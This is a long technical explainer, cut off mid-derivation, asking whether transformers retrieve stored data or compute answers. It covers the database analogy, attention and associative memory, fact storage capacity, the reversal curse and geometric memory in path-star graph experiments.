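# Do transformers learn to reason or to retrieve? What the study of training shows

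## The database picture of language models and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Its estimates depend on the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights automatically by running through an enormous body of text and adjusting them to improve the estimates. Nearly all current language models are variants of the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

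Researchers disagree about what language models learn from training. In the database picture, a model stores items from its training text, and a prompt works as a query that retrieves or blends them. Others hold that training can also produce procedures for computing answers that appear nowhere in the training text. The difference matters most on unfamiliar problems, where stored records are of little use but a procedure may still work. It is often hard to tell from a finished model's correct answer whether the model stored it or computed it. Researchers can also study training dynamics, meaning how a network's weights and behaviour change during training. Much of this work uses small models trained on data the researchers wrote themselves.

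### Two statements of the picture

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, gives a well-known version of the analogy in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (9 October 2023). He starts from word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013. It gave each word a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusted the vectors so that words that often occur together ended up close together. The vectors turned out to support a kind of arithmetic that nobody had trained into them. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen".

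In Chollet's account, a language model does the same thing on a far larger scale, and the result resembles a database that a user consults by prompting. He says it differs from an ordinary database in two ways. First, its data lie in a continuous, interpolative space, where one can move from one item to another and stop in between. A user can therefore retrieve "a lot more than you put into it", though some of the output will be inaccurate or meaningless. Second, it also stores "vector programs", functions that map points in the space to other points. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words about rewriting in a style act as the key to a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. Slightly different wording points to a nearby location and retrieves a slightly different program, which is why Chollet describes prompt engineering as a search.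 He calls the analogy "only a mental model" and advises readers to keep several.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar view from the theory of probability models. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk on 10 March 2026, Shalizi (2026) described generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". He argued that the synthesis follows formulas, as much of human culture does, and that formulas are traditions, so the technology amounts to mechanised tradition. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, identified the formulas as the tropes, templates, conventions and genres that recur in language and code.

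An earlier essay, Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025), explains the mechanism. A language model is a probability model of text, and prompting it is conditioning, so the output is a sample from the text that would probably follow such a prompt. Most prompts are new, so the model has to smooth, which means treating contexts that look different as similar and pooling what followed them. Shalizi compares the result to a library's card catalogue, an idea he credits to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, but he does not claim that the catalogue contains the books. In his notebook on attention and transformers (2023, updated 2026), he writes that models sometimes memorise passages exactly but lack the capacity to memorise all their training text. More recently, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Shalizi described language models as "coarse-grainings"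 of that text, or summaries that discard most of the detail. They add that someone with the right access can trace outputs back to individual source texts.

The 2025 essay goes further and denies that language models are reasoning systems at all. That does not follow from the retrieval account by itself, because a lossy summary of a million worked additions could be either an inexact list of sums or the method of adding, which takes far less space.

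### How a transformer processes a prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Anna lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The model should continue with "Oslo".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each embedding has 8,192 entries (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). The model also adds information about each token's position in the text.

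A transformer compares two vectors using the dot product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. The dot product of (3, 1) and (1, 0) is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. For vectors of a given length, it is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles, so it can measure how well they match.

Attention is the part of the transformer that lets each position take in information from other positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each query with every key, turns these scores into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

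$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Softmax is the function that raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one.

Suppose earlier layers have already gathered each sentence into one position, with a key for the person and a value for the city. Let Anna's key be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1), and let the query at the end of the prompt be (3, 1). The query's dot products with the two keys are 3 and 1. Dividing by √2 and applying softmax gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20, so the output is 0.80 times the vector for Oslo plus 0.20 times the vector for Rome.

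A feed-forward layer then applies the formula max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ to each position separately, where x is the vector at that position and the other symbols are learned weights. Its output at each position therefore depends only on those weights and that vector. Large models stack dozens of attention and feed-forward layers, and a last step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

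Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at 0.2 it is 1.61. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

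$$w_{s+1}=w_s-\epsilon\,\nabla L(w_s).$$

Here w is the set of all the weights, L is the loss and ε is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. If the steps become infinitely small, the rule becomes a differential equation, dw/dt = −∇L(w), known as gradient flow. Mathematicians can sometimes solve this equation exactly, and a solution describes the whole course of training.

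Softmax makes solutions hard to find, so theorists often study linear attention instead. Serret shows that both apply a function to the dot products before weighting the values. Softmax attention uses the exponential, while linear attention leaves the dot products unchanged. In the example, the linear weights are 3 and 1, or 0.75 and 0.25 after dividing by their sum. Doubling the query changes the softmax weights to about 0.94 and 0.06, which nearly selects a single item, but the linear weights keep their ratio of three to one. Studies of training often drop the division too. Even then, linear attention is not a linear function of the prompt. The query, keys and values all come from the same embeddings, so doubling every embedding multiplies the output by eight.

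The prompt about Anna contains its own answer, so a model can complete it through in-context learning, which means solving a task from information or examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The answer to "The capital of Norway is" would have to come from the weights, which is called in-weights learning. The database picture covers both, treating the prompt as the database for in-context learning and the weights as the database for in-weights learning.

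### Why attention looks like a lookup

The words "query", "key" and "value" suggest a database. Shalizi's notebook traces them, tentatively, to the associative array, a standard data type that returns a value for each key. Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a textbook chapter, explains attention as a soft version of database lookup. In a database with two records, suppose key 2 has the value 10 and key 5 has the value 20. An exact lookup returns 20 for the query 5 and nothing for the query 4. A soft lookup instead weights every record by how close its key is to the query. In the textbook's version, the query 4 puts a weight of about 0.05 on the first record and 0.95 on the second, and returns about 19.5. Concentrating the weight on the closest record brings the result nearer to exact lookup, and spreading it evenly brings the result nearer to a plain average. The idea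 is older than neural language models. Shalizi's notebook identifies attention with kernel smoothing, a method of averaging over similar cases that the statisticians Nadaraya and Watson published independently in 1964.

Attention resembles a database lookup, but its formula doesn't determine what the trained weights contain or what a stack of attention layers computes. In a language model, the records that attention searches are the tokens of the current prompt, and the training text is no longer available. Training also sets the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it determines what counts as a match. A lookup can also be one step in a calculation, just as a computer's processor fetches values from memory while it adds and multiplies.

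### Three versions and what they predict

The database picture combines three claims. Under exact lookup, the model stores separate items and returns the one that matches the prompt. Under interpolation, it returns a blend of stored items, weighted by their similarity to the prompt. Under program retrieval, it stores procedures, and the prompt determines which one runs and supplies the input.

An ordinary database has three properties that studies of training can check for in a language model. First, its records are independent, so adding one does not change the others, and two facts stay unlinked unless someone links them. Second, it returns only what someone put in, or blends of those entries if the database allows them. Third, its contents do not depend on how they were loaded. If a language model works like a database, two training runs that fit the same data equally well should end with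 the same contents, regardless of the starting weights, the order of the examples or the length of training.

Exact lookup makes all three predictions in their strongest form. It already seems unlikely to explain everything a language model does, since models respond sensibly to prompts that match no stored text and could not hold all their training text. It is still a plausible explanation of how models recall particular facts, such as a person's date of birth, that nobody could work out from other information. The closest equivalent in a network is an associative memory, a weight matrix that links pairs of otherwise unrelated embeddings.

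Interpolation is harder to define. Some simple models do it literally. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that linear models and kernel methods make a prediction by measuring how similar the new input is to every training example and weighting the known answers accordingly. If the similarity measure is fixed in advance, this account can be tested, because it implies that the model will fail wherever a case's nearest neighbours have the wrong answer. One such case is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so the closest neighbours of every string have the opposite answer.

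Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the claim to deep networks. The theorem says that, in the limit of small training steps, the trained model's output y for a new input x has the form

$$y=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b,$$

where the sum runs over the training examples x_i, the coefficients a_i reflect how strongly the loss responded to each example, and b is the output of the untrained model. The kernel K measures similarity in an unusual way. Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the weights would have moved the model's outputs for both, added up over the whole of training. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, which a new input matches all at once. On this reading deep learning does not discover new representations of the data, and its performance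 should fall off away from the training examples.

This is the most rigorous version of the interpolation view, and the mathematics is sound, but the theorem is too general to decide whether models reason or retrieve. It covers every differentiable model trained by gradient descent. Even if a network learned to add perfectly, one could still write its answers as a sum over training examples, with the rule for addition contained in the similarity measure K. K also depends on the path the weights took during training, so this version of the database picture no longer predicts that training history leaves no trace. Domingos also notes that, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients change with the input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found that dependence hard to interpret and rewrote the result without it. They then trained networks on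 tasks of increasing difficulty. The networks interpolated perfectly on the simplest tasks, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on samples too unlike the training data. Courtois and colleagues took this failure as support for Domingos. But the theorem applies equally to the tasks where the networks succeeded, so it cannot explain why they failed on this one.

A stricter, geometric definition counts a new case as an interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region with no dents or holes that contains every example. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that new cases almost never do. For points spread evenly through a ball, the number of examples needed to make a new case likely to fall inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the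 number of dimensions. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. The paper found the same pattern in ImageNet photographs. When each photograph was described by 10 of the numbers that a trained network computes for it, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull, but with 30 numbers only 1% did. The claim that models interpolate is therefore false of nearly every working model under the strict definition, but true of every trained model under Domingos's. An experiment can test the claim only if the similarity measure is specified in advance.

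Program retrieval, as Chollet states it, is too loose to be proved wrong, because he allows the stored functions to be "arbitrarily complex". If a model correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together, one can say that it retrieved the addition program, and if it gets the sum wrong, that the prompt pointed to the wrong place. The analogy still works as advice on writing prompts, which is what Chollet offered it for. It also concedes a good deal to the view that models reason, since a model that retrieves a procedure and runs it on a new input has computed the answer. The claim becomes testable if we add the condition, which Chollet does not impose, that the model has a fixed stock of programs from training and that a prompt can select or blend them but cannot produce a new one. Such a model should fail on a task its programs don't cover, or treat it as the nearest task they do cover.

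| Version | Are records independent? | Can anything new come out? | Does training history matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Yes | No | No |
| Interpolation, similarity fixed in advance | Yes in storage, though answers mix them | Only blends | No |
| Interpolation, similarity set by training | No | Only "blends", in a sense that covers every trained model | Yes |
| Program retrieval, fixed stock | No prediction | New answers, but no new programs | No prediction |
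| Program retrieval, any program | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

### What counts as reasoning

The word "reasoning" causes as much trouble as "database". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveyed definitions in the field, found that they leave the meaning unclear, and argued that language models do not reason in any of the usual senses. Højer describes a model as a mapping from contexts to probabilities for the next token, and attributes its apparent logic to regularities in the data. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models do reason, because current ones handle everyday kinds of inference such as generalising from instances. Højer's description is accurate, but like Domingos's theorem it is too broad. It would also fit a program that carried out long addition without error, one digit at a time.

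An operational definition avoids part of this dispute. A model reasons about a type of problem if it gives right answers to cases whose answers were not in its training data, and computes those answers from parts it knows. Suppose the training text contains "Anna lives in Oslo" and "Oslo is in Norway", but never connects Anna with Norway. A model that names Anna's country by applying the second fact to the result of the first has composed the two facts. One such success proves little, because a model that always guessed "Norway" would also get it right, so experimenters need many cases and have to rule out easy guesses. The definition is undemanding by philosophical standards and does not cover awareness or deliberation. Højer would call the same success inference. Exact lookup cannot meet the definition, and interpolation with a fixed similarity measure meets it only where the neighbours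 happen to agree.

The definition requires knowing what was in the training data, and for a model that has read much of the web this is very hard to establish. Shalizi's notebook mentions sites that collect university problem sets together with their solutions, and warns that a lot of surprising ability may come from such material. In a small model the experimenter writes every training example and can hold some cases back. Weights that fit the training cases one by one and fail on the rest form a memorising solution. Weights that compute the underlying rule form a general solution. Both can reach the same low loss in training, so the evidence has to come from out-of-distribution tests, whose cases differ from the training cases in some systematic way. Four kinds are common:

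- Unseen pairs. The model has met each part, but never this combination, for instance 3 + 6 after training on 3 + 5 and 4 + 6. Exact lookup fails here, while a good blend of neighbouring answers can pass.
- Unseen tasks. The prompt gives examples of a rule that training never included, and the model has to apply it to a new input. A fixed stock of programs should fall short.
- Unseen paths. Training supplies single links, such as which places are neighbours, and the test asks about places several links apart. Independent records offer no help unless the model chains them.
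- Larger instances. The numbers are longer, or the networks of links bigger, than any in training. A rule that holds at every size should carry over, and a blend of small cases generally will not.

A score on these tests is not conclusive, since a model may pass by using a shortcut or fail because it has learned only part of a rule. Researchers therefore also compare the pattern of a network's answers with what each candidate strategy would produce. For example, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a network throughout training with ideal predictors that either memorise the training set or generalise beyond it. The network moves from one strategy to another in distinct stages.

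## How gradient descent writes a fact into a weight matrix

Much of the research on which weights hold a fact, such as the capital of Norway, treats feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and some of it edits individual facts by changing the weights in those layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews this work. The simplest mathematical model of such a store is an associative memory, a single weight matrix that maps the embedding of a question to the embedding of its answer. Theorists can follow its training step by step.

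### A fact as an outer product

Give each country x a key e_x and each city y an answer embedding u_y, all of them vectors of length 1 with d entries. The embeddings stay fixed, and training changes only the d by d matrix W. To answer a question, the model multiplies the key by W, takes the dot product of the result with every answer embedding, and picks the city with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(y\mid x)=u_y^{\top}We_x.$$

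The matrix that stores the facts is a sum of outer products, one for each fact:

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top},$$

where f(x) is the right answer for x. An outer product u eᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of e. Multiplying it by a new key e′ gives u times the dot product of e and e′. Each stored fact therefore returns its answer in proportion to how well its own key matches the question.

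Suppose the facts Norway–Oslo, Italy–Rome and Japan–Tokyo have the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Norway's key has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other two, so We_Norway is the embedding of Oslo. If Italy's key is instead (0.3, 0.954, 0), its length is still 1, but its dot product with Norway's key is 0.3. This makes We_Norway the embedding of Oslo plus 0.3 times the embedding of Rome. If the answer embeddings are orthogonal, the scores are 1 for Oslo, 0.3 for Rome and 0 for Tokyo. Oslo still scores highest, but the stored fact about Italy has raised Rome's score on a question about Norway.

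Gradient descent can write this matrix in one step. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that this is easiest to see with a loss equal to minus the total score of the right answers. The derivative of u ᵀWe with respect to W is u eᵀ, so a step of size 1 from W = 0 produces exactly the sum above. The usual loss for language models gives nearly the same result. For a single fact, gradient descent adds to W a multiple of

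$$\Big(u_{f(x)}-\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,u_z\Big)e_x^{\top},$$

where p(z | x) is the probability that the model currently gives to answer z. At W = 0 all answers are equally probable, so the step writes the right answer minus the average of all the answers. When the answer embeddings are nearly orthogonal, subtracting the average lowers every score by about the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. The step writes these outer products whatever the keys are, but the model can read them back reliably only if the keys are nearly orthogonal too. Later steps are smaller for facts the model already knows, because the bracket shrinks towards zero as the right answer's probability approaches 1.

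### How many facts fit

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so perfectly orthogonal keys allow only d facts. Random vectors allow many more. In high dimensions they are nearly orthogonal, with dot products of around 1/√d. If W holds n facts with random embeddings, the score of a wrong answer y to the question x is

$$u_y^{\top}We_x=\sum_k (u_y\cdot u_{f(k)})(e_k\cdot e_x).$$

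Almost every term is the product of two dot products of size 1/√d, so it has a size of about 1/d and a random sign. Adding n such terms gives about √n/d, since positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The right answer scores about 1, so recall works as long as √n/d is well below 1, or equivalently, n is well below d².

Nichani and colleagues proved that W can store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. W has d² entries, so its capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. No method could do much better, because storing n arbitrary choices among M answers takes at least n log M bits.

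The logarithm arises because the right answer has to beat the highest of n − 1 competing scores, not just a typical one. The largest of n normally distributed numbers is about √(2 log n) times their usual size. Setting √(2n log n)/d equal to 1 gives d² = 2n log n. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this is the exact limit for any matrix W when d is large and the embeddings are random. For d = 1,000 the formula gives about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 with orthogonal keys. They also proved that the plain sum of outer products, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972, works once d² exceeds 8n log n, which guarantees about 13,000 facts for the same d.

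Further training can close the gap between the plain sum and the limit. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) derived the same limit using statistical physics and worked out how the best matrix differs from the plain sum. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, and some fall below a competitor's. In the best matrix, each right answer scores just above the highest level its competitors reach. This requires adjusting for all the other facts, so the matrix no longer stores each fact as a separate entry.

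Capacity also depends on how many questions share an answer. If the facts link cities to continents, every European city adds its outer product to the same answer. With n cities and M continents, n/M random terms of size 1/√d add up to about √(n/(Md)) for each continent. When M is small, only about d facts fit. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) analysed this case in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*. All these limits assume fixed embeddings. When Cabannes and colleagues also trained the embeddings, two dimensions were enough to sort 100 inputs into five classes without error, because training could move the inputs next to their answers. Storage in the positions of embeddings is called geometric memory.

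A transformer must also identify what is being asked before it can recall the answer. Nichani and colleagues built a task in which each prompt contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. They proved that one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer can answer every question if the parameters of either layer grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In their construction, attention picks out the subject and relation, and the outer products supply the answer. In their experiments, the number of facts that trained models stored grew linearly with the total number of parameters, and extra attention parameters could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer. They write of factual recall, "Language models thus act as databases", and the comparison works well for capacity.

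### How often a fact appears

Interference is worse when some facts are much more common than others. A gradient step over the whole dataset weights each outer product by how often its fact appears. Suppose Italy's capital appears four times as often as Norway's, and the two countries' keys still have a dot product of 0.3. After one step from zero, the question about Norway returns Oslo with a weight of 1 and Rome with a weight of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The model answers "Rome", although the training data pair Norway only with Oslo.

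More training corrects this if the matrix has enough room. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, solved the case of orthogonal keys and two possible answers exactly. Let m be the margin, the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. Under gradient flow it follows

$$(1+e^{m})\,\frac{dm}{dt}=c,$$

where c is proportional to the frequency of the fact. The margin rises steadily at first and later grows only like log(ct). A fact that is ten times as common reaches any given margin ten times sooner, but late in training its lead is only about log 10, or 2.3, and both margins are still growing. In the long run the matrix gives common and rare facts equal shares of its capacity.

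When keys are correlated, training reaches much the same result, though less smoothly. If two facts have overlapping keys, large gradient steps on the common fact can temporarily erase the rare one, making the loss jump before both are learned. Cabannes and colleagues saw similar spikes and rising margins in a small two-layer transformer that learned to copy from its prompt using an induction head, a circuit made of several such memories.

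When there are more facts than dimensions, rare facts may never catch up. In simulations with five facts in three dimensions, the model favoured the most common ones. But minimising the loss does not always minimise the number of wrong answers. In some two-dimensional examples, the matrix with the lowest loss got the most common fact wrong because the other facts pulled the matrix too far in a different direction.

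The 2023 work on scaling laws measured how this affects error when frequencies follow a Zipf law, with the x-th most common fact appearing at a rate proportional to 1/x^α. If the embeddings have width d and the memory stores about d of the most common facts with equal weight, the error falls as d^(−(α−1)). Weighting every fact by its frequency, as one step on a very large batch does, slows this to d^(−(α−1)/2α). With α = 2, making the embeddings ten times as wide cuts the error by a factor of 10 under equal weighting, but only 1.8 under frequency weighting. Training on T examples adds a separate error of about T^(−1+1/α) from facts that never appeared in training, which added capacity can't remove.

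Cabannes and colleagues found that small batches and large steps bring the weights closer to equal but risk overwriting earlier facts, while small steps protect stored facts but leave out rare ones. The training algorithm also affects how well facts are retrieved, unlike in a database, where the method of loading records makes no difference to retrieval. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) contrasts common facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, with rare ones, such as the boiling point of thulium. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an algorithm that keeps the directions in which the gradient would change the matrix but makes the changes equally strong. If the embeddings are orthogonal, the gradient's original strengths in those directions are roughly the frequencies of the facts, so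 Muon's first step writes common and rare facts with nearly equal weight.

Frequency can also produce a recognisable kind of wrong answer. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified linear-attention model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with up to 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss fell, stayed level for a while and then dropped to zero. During the level stage, which they call hallucination, the model used the relation and ignored the subject. A question about the capital of France would produce the capital of a random country, whereas a database with a missing record would return nothing. This happens because each relation appears with every subject, so its associations receive more updates than those of any one subject. Their proof assumes that there are many more subjects than relations.

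### Why facts are stored in one direction

The outer product for Norway and Oslo lets the model answer questions about Norway. To answer which country Oslo is the capital of, the model has to multiply W by Oslo's key. The outer product then contributes the embedding of Oslo times the dot product of the keys for Norway and Oslo, which is close to zero. The reverse question needs a different outer product, with Norway as the answer and Oslo as the key. The gradient for "The capital of Norway is Oslo" does not contain it, because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The two outer products differ even if each word has the same vector as a key and as an answer, because swapping the vectors changes the matrix.

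Large language models fail in this way too. A model that has learned "Tom is the parent of John" often cannot conclude that John is the child of Tom, a failure known as the reversal curse. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, traced it to the gradient. They first studied a single matrix with random, nearly orthogonal embeddings. The training data contained many pairs in both directions, which gave the model a chance to learn that one direction implies the other, and one pair in a single direction. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reverse direction. They proved that under gradient flow, with high probability,

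$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon},$$

where ε can be as small as one likes if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth still leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of its starting value. The proof needs a very high dimension, although in their experiments one of the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough.

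Their second theorem covers a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A". The probability of an unseen reverse answer never rises above 1/M, where M is now the size of the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a random guess. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The weights start at zero, each token has its own row in the matrix that determines the answer, and the last token of the prompt, which is the arrow, cannot attend to itself. The prediction therefore depends only on the entity, not the arrow, so this model could not represent a rule about reversing relations even if the data followed one.

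The experiments with deeper models are better evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer transformers based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The training data contained 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, the models learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals. These models had enough layers to represent a rule, but 140 examples may be too few to learn one from.

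Other researchers have reduced the reversal curse by adding reversed text to the training data, or by letting the model use words on both sides of a gap. Zhu and colleagues warn that such changes may harm performance on other tasks. They also found that the curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so it is a limit on in-weights learning rather than on what a transformer can compute.

The reversal curse counts against the database picture only for some kinds of database. A user can search a table of countries and capitals by either column. An associative array, the data type that Shalizi's notebook links to attention's keys and values, only allows lookup from key to value, so it would produce the reversal curse. The curse also fits the prediction that records are independent.

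The same reasoning applies to chains of facts. Zhu and colleagues proved that their one-layer model can learn "A → B" and "B → C" almost perfectly and still give C no more than chance probability when asked to go directly from A to C, because training on the two facts separately never strengthens the weight from A to C. If the model writes out B first, it can then look up C. They use this to explain why chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes intermediate steps, helps. By the definition of reasoning used here, the weights can compose the two facts only with the help of the written text.

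### Associations in ordinary text

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (ICLR, 2026), Im, Oh and colleagues worked out what gradient descent writes when the training data are natural language rather than a list of facts with matching keys and answers. Their model has several attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and its weight matrices have a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The weights start close to zero, and early in training one term of the gradient is much larger than the rest. Keeping only that term gives a formula for each matrix. The formulas combine three statistics of the training text, which the researchers call basis functions.

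The bigram mapping records which words directly follow which. For words i and j it is

$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(j | i) is how often j comes next, and |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary. After s steps of size η, the output matrix is approximately sη times this mapping. It is the same one-step write as for the capitals, added up over every pair of neighbouring words in the corpus: the following word minus the average, multiplied by the word before it.

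The interchangeability mapping, B̄ᵀB̄, links words that tend to follow the same words. In the children's stories used for training, it connects "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". The context mapping links a word to those that appear anywhere before it, as with "fish" and "pond". The value matrices combine the context and bigram mappings, and the matrices that determine where attention goes use all three.

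Together these mappings produce associations that may not appear in the text. If "pond" often comes before "fish", the leading terms raise the probability of "fish" after "pond", along with that of other words used like "fish", even if those words never appeared near "pond". This goes beyond exact lookup and resembles the smoothing that Shalizi describes. The similarity between words is also learned in training, so it belongs with the looser version of interpolation.

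The theorem covers only the beginning of training. For the three-layer model that Im and colleagues tested, with sequences of 200 tokens and a step size of 0.005, its conditions hold for about five steps. In practice, the trained weights agreed with the formulas for much longer. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in scale, never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. With steps ten times as large, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to a random guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to a guess among about 210, so the formulas describe a model that is still poor at predicting text.

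They also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model whose developers released copies saved during training. Pythia has feed-forward layers and several attention heads per layer, so the formulas don't apply directly to its weights. The researchers instead compared patterns of similarity between words, using text from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Early on, the patterns in the embeddings closely matched the theory in every layer, and the patterns in the attention weights did so in every layer except the first. The match weakened over the 512 steps they examined, starting in the earlier layers. Im and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights were coming to encode richer knowledge than word associations. But the measurements show only that the weights were moving away from these three statistics, which would happen whether the model was learning rules or memorising longer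 passages.

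## Why memorised facts can end up arranged as a map

In an ordinary transformer, gradient descent changes the embeddings as well as the matrices that link them. That matters most when the facts are connected, as in a list of which countries share a border. A model could store each border as a separate link between arbitrary vectors. Alternatively, training could move the embeddings until nearby countries had similar vectors, and the model could then infer the borders from their positions. Those positions would also contain information about countries that share no border.

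Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that transformers often learn the second arrangement, geometric memory, even when a lookup table would fit the training data just as well.

### The path-star experiments

The main test uses a path-star graph, a network with a root at the centre and many separate arms of equal length, each ending in a leaf. Each node is a token named with an arbitrary number, so its name doesn't indicate its position.

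The training data contain two kinds of example. In an edge-memorisation example, the model receives a node and must output one of its neighbours. Together these examples cover every link in the graph, in both directions. In a path-finding example, the model receives a leaf and must output the whole path from the root to it. In the largest experiments, the researchers trained the model on path-finding examples for 75% of the leaves and tested it on the rest. The training data therefore included every link on a test path, but only in separate examples.

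The first step away from the root is the difficult one. Suppose an arm runs from the root through p, q and r to the leaf s. Given s, the model has to choose p from all the root's neighbours. A lookup table links s to r, r to q and q to p, so the model would need three lookups in a row before it could write p. The rest of the path is easy, because each node follows from the one before it.

A transformer can represent such a chain of lookups, but learning it should be very hard. The training signal depends only on the final answer, and a chain with one wrong step usually does no better than one with every step wrong, so the gradient gives little guidance until the whole chain is right. With ten candidate operations per step, a nine-step chain would have a billion possible combinations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues present this argument as an intuition. Existing proofs of hardness cover related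 problems, and nobody has extended them to this one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan originally designed the path-star graph to defeat models that learn by predicting the next token. In their version, each prompt lists the links of a new graph in random order, and the model has to find a path through it. Transformers soon learn to predict the later nodes by looking up the previous node's neighbour in the list. Those later nodes then provide no training signal, so the model has to learn the first step in isolation, and it fails. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure on graphs with only 2, 10 and 20 arms, where accuracy stayed at chance.

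By contrast, when the graph was in the weights, transformers with 12 layers learned graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths. With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first step is right once in 10,000 attempts. Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention, also succeeded. Accuracy on unseen paths still reached 100% in the best cases when only the first step counted towards the path-finding loss.

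Two further results suggest that these models do not chain lookups. A model that traced the path back from the leaf should learn the node next to the leaf first and the node next to the root last. That order appeared in the prompt version when the researchers blocked the copying shortcut, but not here. In another experiment, they froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else. The model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. This evidence is preliminary because a different training setup might succeed, but it suggests that the solution depends on changing the embeddings.

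### Two ways to store a link

Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u. An associative memory scores the answer v to the prompt u as Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the matrix W is the sum of the outer products for all the links. In the simplest geometric memory, there is no W:

$$\text{score}(v\mid u)=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

The links now have to be in the embeddings themselves.

Take two separate chains, a–b–c and d–e–f. The lookup table for the first chain is its adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair:

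$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

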